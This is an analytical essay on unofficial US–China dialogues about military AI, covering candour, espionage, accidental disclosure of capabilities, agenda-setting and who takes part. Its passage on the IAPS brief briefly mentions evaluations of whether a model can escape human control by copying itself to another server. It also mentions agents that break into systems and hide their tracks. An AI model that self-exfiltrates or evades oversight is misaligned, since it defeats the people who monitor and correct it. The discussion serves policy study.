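The fullest account of the first complaint is the Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, which draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts from 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. The analysts said that Chinese institutions needed central government approval to host foreigners, and that officials vetted the topics and guests. New rules generally limited Chinese scholars to one foreign trip a year. In the meetings, many Chinese participants kept to official talking points, especially in front of colleagues. One analyst had moved away from Track 2 because he heard little beyond the "Xi Catechism". Others described a one-way exchange in which Americans supplied analysis and Chinese visitors brought lists of questions that seemed to come from officials in Beijing.

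Several of the analysts also said that Fu Ying, who co-founded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue a year later, preferred American partners she considered sympathetic to Beijing, kept out people with challenging views, and sought out experts who might soon enter government. The analysts were anonymous and were not talking about AI. The American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does not fit their description well, since its leader, Colin Kahl, is a former Pentagon official.

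The two sides also prepare differently. Wheeler (2014) reviewed the nuclear talks in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. Chinese participants had told Americans that they held regular coordination sessions before meetings, but nobody organised them for the American side. When a Pentagon agency gathered American experts on such talks for a workshop in 2008, many had never met. Wheeler also found the Chinese "expert at avoiding answering questions" and reluctant to send their best-connected strategists.

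One reply is that Chinese participants are worth talking to because of their ties to the state, as Soviet scientists at Pugwash were. Problems arise when a meeting's label hides those ties. CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021), from a policy centre at the University of Ottawa, describes one supposed Track 2 meeting as closer to a "high-level Chinese lobbying campaign", and adds that this is not necessarily bad if everyone knows it. The Asia Society's August 2026 meeting in Beijing was more open about its connections. The Communist Party's International Department co-hosted it, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), and the organisers called it Track 1.5.

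Americans carry messages for their government too, so a Chinese professor could fairly ask how independent his American counterparts are. In November 2023, a week before Biden and Xi met in California, half a dozen senior retired US officers held talks in Beijing with retired Chinese officers of similar rank. The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out China's position. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time of the Beijing talks, says her colleagues used Track 2 meetings to float ideas for restarting contacts between the two militaries, then negotiated through official channels.

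The remaining imbalance is in candour, and the evidence on it conflicts. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS that she had joined several "very substantive" Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Shanahan has noticed that Chinese participants have become more willing to admit that they trail the United States in some areas and want to talk anyway. But people who find such meetings empty tend to stop going, as some of Hoover's analysts had, so those who still attend are likely to describe them more favourably.

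A critic who hears only slogans at one meeting may describe it accurately but still misjudge the series. Wheeler thought the Americans' knowledge grew modestly and slowly over a series of meetings, but judged the talks worth continuing. One sign of candour is whether Chinese experts disagree with each other in front of foreigners, which they began to do in the nuclear dialogue only after several years.

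Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than its predecessors did. If so, part of the imbalance comes from Washington, because a Chinese expert who reports to an interested ministry has an advantage over an American whose former government colleagues no longer ask about the talks.

### Spies in the room

The former senior US official who spoke to DefenseScoop is sure that every meeting includes "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us", but does not mind because "we actually want to impart information". A Chinese intelligence report might reach decision-makers faster than a professor's memo.

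This works for messages the Americans have prepared, such as an explanation of why weapons need testing in bad weather. It is less convincing for claims Beijing would have to take on trust. Intelligence officers discount information that a source obviously wants them to have, so a claim that American weapons are safe gains little credibility from appearing in a secret report.

Spies also want information that participants don't mean to share. They may be interested in the contents of a participant's phone, or in which retired official has money troubles and which professor expects a job in the next administration. Hoover's analysts named two Chinese bodies that host Track 2 dialogues or conferences on US–China relations and have links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Meeting in a neutral country, as Brookings and Tsinghua do, makes surveillance harder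 but does not stop spies from recruiting participants as sources. Participants on both sides also have to follow counterintelligence and export control rules, which Wheeler says makes long professional friendships difficult.

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, has the opposite worry, that Washington will learn too little if it stops talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her argument that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going, how it is getting there, and where it succeeds or fails. She was defending official talks, but the argument also applies to unofficial ones. However, Chu spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities well enough to exploit them, which gives a Chinese security official who reads her remarks a good reason to tell his experts to say less.

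Whether the exchange of information is worthwhile depends on what each side can learn elsewhere. As in the nuclear dialogue, the Americans may hear less than they tell, but they have fewer other sources for what they hear, because the Pentagon publishes far more about its AI testing than the Chinese military does.

### Secrets that slip out in talk about safety

Participants can also give away dangerous information when no spy is present. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguishes two ways this can happen. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, as when an engineer explains a better way to train a model. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's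 or developer's existing systems are, as when a retired admiral mentions that his navy's software cannot recognise ships in fog.

Safety research can cause proliferation because some of it makes AI more useful. Engineers developed training on human feedback partly to make models behave as people want, but a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to a weapons designer.

Experts can also reveal information through the topics they raise. If American experts keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. They could draw the same conclusion from news that a company has suddenly tightened its precautions. Guest and Williams write that a rival could use such knowledge to attack a weakness, prepare against a strength, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain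 about what it faces.

Convenors are less sure that disclosure would speed up an arms race. In one formal model of a technology race, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In a later model, this happens only where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of being first. Information could calm a race if each side had been overestimating the other.

The brief recommends subjects that people can discuss using public information. For each theme, the authors also indicate where the risk would rise:

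| Theme | Safer to discuss | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | New institutions and "red lines" | Private test results offered as evidence |
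| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should publish | How a company protects its model's weights |
| Causes of accidents and misuse | Published research | Faults seen in unreleased systems |
| Safety techniques | Detecting abnormal behaviour; preventing failures between interacting systems | Techniques that also make models more capable |
| Evaluations | Access for auditors; tests of whether a model can evade oversight | Tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons |

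They would keep the technical details of testing for offensive abilities off the agenda. Evaluators often use careful prompting or extra training to bring out the ability they are testing for, because a test without much effort behind it proves little. A good method for finding out whether a model can help with a biological weapon is therefore partly a method for getting that help. A rival that cannot measure its own model's offensive abilities may also find it harder to plan around them.

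Guest and Williams consider it safer to share tests of whether a model can escape human control, for instance by copying itself to another server. In 2024 they found it hard to imagine a country using that ability as a weapon, though they admitted that such tests might help people build better AI agents. Their argument looks weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face, because a state hacker would also want AI agents that get into other systems and hide their tracks.

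*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) covers similar risks and adds that cooperation can give a rival opportunities to do harm. That concern is more serious for joint research than for a two-day meeting.

The IAPS brief covers advanced AI in general, but its categories also apply to weapons. By its standards, the INHR/CNAS experts could fairly safely discuss how to plan tests and which criteria to publish. Sharing actual test results is riskier, because a record of faults that makes a claim of accident believable also shows an enemy when to attack. Guest and Williams do not count information that a government chooses to release as unintended disclosure, so part of the difficulty is who decides to release it. A defence ministry may reasonably disclose a weakness to gain credibility, but a retired general who does so to build trust is making the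 ministry's decision for it.

The list leaves open how to weigh secrecy against safety. It helps a convenor who has already decided to be cautious, but following it strictly would mean avoiding some of the conversations that could prevent an accident.

### Who chooses the subjects

Convenors pick topics that funders will pay for and that both governments will let their experts discuss, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Biological terrorism is on the agenda, while state weapons programmes are mostly absent. American restrictions on chip exports are also an awkward subject. According to Afina and Mannsperger in *Benchmark I*, at a United Nations conference in 2025 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, named export controls as a cause of the distrust between AI powers. Guest and Williams were unsure whether discussing the controls in Track 2 would be productive and left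 the question out of their brief.

One way to choose topics more systematically is to look for what the two countries already agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues did this in 2025 by comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The documents included laws, regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars and papers from AI companies. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and marked 430 passages that described a risk from AI or a way of governing it. They then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

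| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about how a system works; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, failure in unusual conditions, decisions nobody can explain | Evaluations, outside audits, registration, adversarial testing, labels on AI-made content |
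| Weak | Privacy | Legal liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information |

The United States and China agreed more about the risks than about what to do. Documents from both countries listed chemical and biological weapons among AI's dangerous capabilities, but in different ways. In American texts, the question was how much AI would add to what a malicious person could already do. One Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. One proposal was that governments discuss national security risks and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies, while Track 2 groups take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power or using AI to test other AI.

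The study has several weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. Two of them rated each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not measure how consistently its members had marked the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese government's AI safety framework of September 2024 came too late to be included.

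The larger limit for military AI is that these are civilian texts. They show that both countries want systems to be reliable, which the American standard defines as performing "as required, without failure". They do not show what either military requires, how many failures it would accept, or whether it would tell a rival about them. The study also left out international declarations to focus on what each government tells its own people. The two countries can also use the same term but disagree about its meaning, as they did with autonomous weapons.

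Siddiqui and colleagues add that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where two governments already agree. Their experts may have little left to settle there. Talks may achieve more where the documents conflict or don't cover an issue, as with the command of nuclear forces.

An agenda that both sides accept easily may leave out what each fears most. The convenors' best answer is that a group has to begin somewhere and can move on to harder subjects later, as the Brookings–Tsinghua war games did. Having each side write some of the scenarios also limits either side's power to steer the discussion. But the two governments' different worries still affect the talks. According to KPBS, Americans concentrate on cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Beijing cares more about the stability of its political system and making its own hardware.

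### Who is missing

Track 2 talks most obviously lack serving officers. Many of the military participants have retired, and their knowledge of secret systems quickly goes out of date. An American general who left the Pentagon in 2020 never commanded a force that used today's language models. Track 1.5 meetings can include serving officers, as the nuclear dialogue did, but officers who still want promotion are likely to speak more carefully.

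Talks without AI companies have another gap, since the companies' engineers know of faults in the models that generals may not have seen. R. David Edelman, of the Brookings team, said on the Brookings podcast that meetings between governments generally exclude companies, although private firms largely created modern AI. Unofficial talks can invite them more easily. The INHR/CNAS group included people from companies, and the guests on CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast hosted by Xiao Qian, included a director of Alibaba's research institute. One segment covered what industry could contribute to Track 2. Firms have reason to hesitate, however, because an employee might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

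India and Pakistan have unofficial talks, but it is unclear whether these cover military AI. Their experts, parliamentarians and former diplomats met at least four times after the two countries fought in May 2025, according to The Financial Express' *India, Pakistan ‘held multiple back-channel talks’ after Operation Sindoor*. Two meetings were Track 1.5 and two were Track 2. ThePrint describes a December 2025 meeting at which former officers looked for ways to stop a conflict from escalating. AI would fit that agenda well. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that AI can make nuclear war more likely even when it is not part of nuclear command. Leaders may escalate quickly if drones and better surveillance convince them that an enemy is watching or targeting their command systems.

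India and Pakistan each have some contact with the existing dialogues. An Indian general took part in the INHR talks. In May 2026 American and Pakistani experts and officials held their second online workshop on fail-safe reviews, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). Neither gives Indian and Pakistani officers a place to discuss what they would do if one side's drone attacked the wrong target.

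Russians have attended the P5 roundtables that Strategic Foresight Group helped run and some of the earlier INHR meetings. At the 2025 conference in Geneva, Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian participant, argued for wider membership because states left out of drafting the rules have a reason to reopen them later. This would be a serious problem in Russia's case because of the weapons it has.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which organised that conference, offers one answer to the objection that the talks include too narrow a group. UNIDIR's *RAISE* describes the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which the institute began with Microsoft in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. Most of the first participants came from industry and research, with a few government representatives, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The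 roundtable later worked with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Kenya's defence ministry on an IGF workshop, *Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

Talks that include more countries cover different subjects. Afina and Mannsperger report that at the 2025 conference, an official from Singapore's defence ministry complained that training for smaller states often covers only the risks of military AI, which leaves them badly placed to judge its uses for themselves. A South African speaker wanted data centres and digital infrastructure for Africa. These demands are reasonable, but a US–China group on nuclear command would be unlikely to discuss them. Wider talks also raise the question of funding again, because Microsoft sells the technology under discussion and, along with six governments, helps pay for UNIDIR's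 work on it.

Large open conferences are also poor places to admit a weakness or rehearse a crisis between two particular countries. Participants in small dialogues can do both, then share what is safe to share. Xiao Qian told the Geneva audience that one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security", which had long caused confusion in the US–China talks. A delegate from Nairobi or Singapore could use that warning without having attended the talks.
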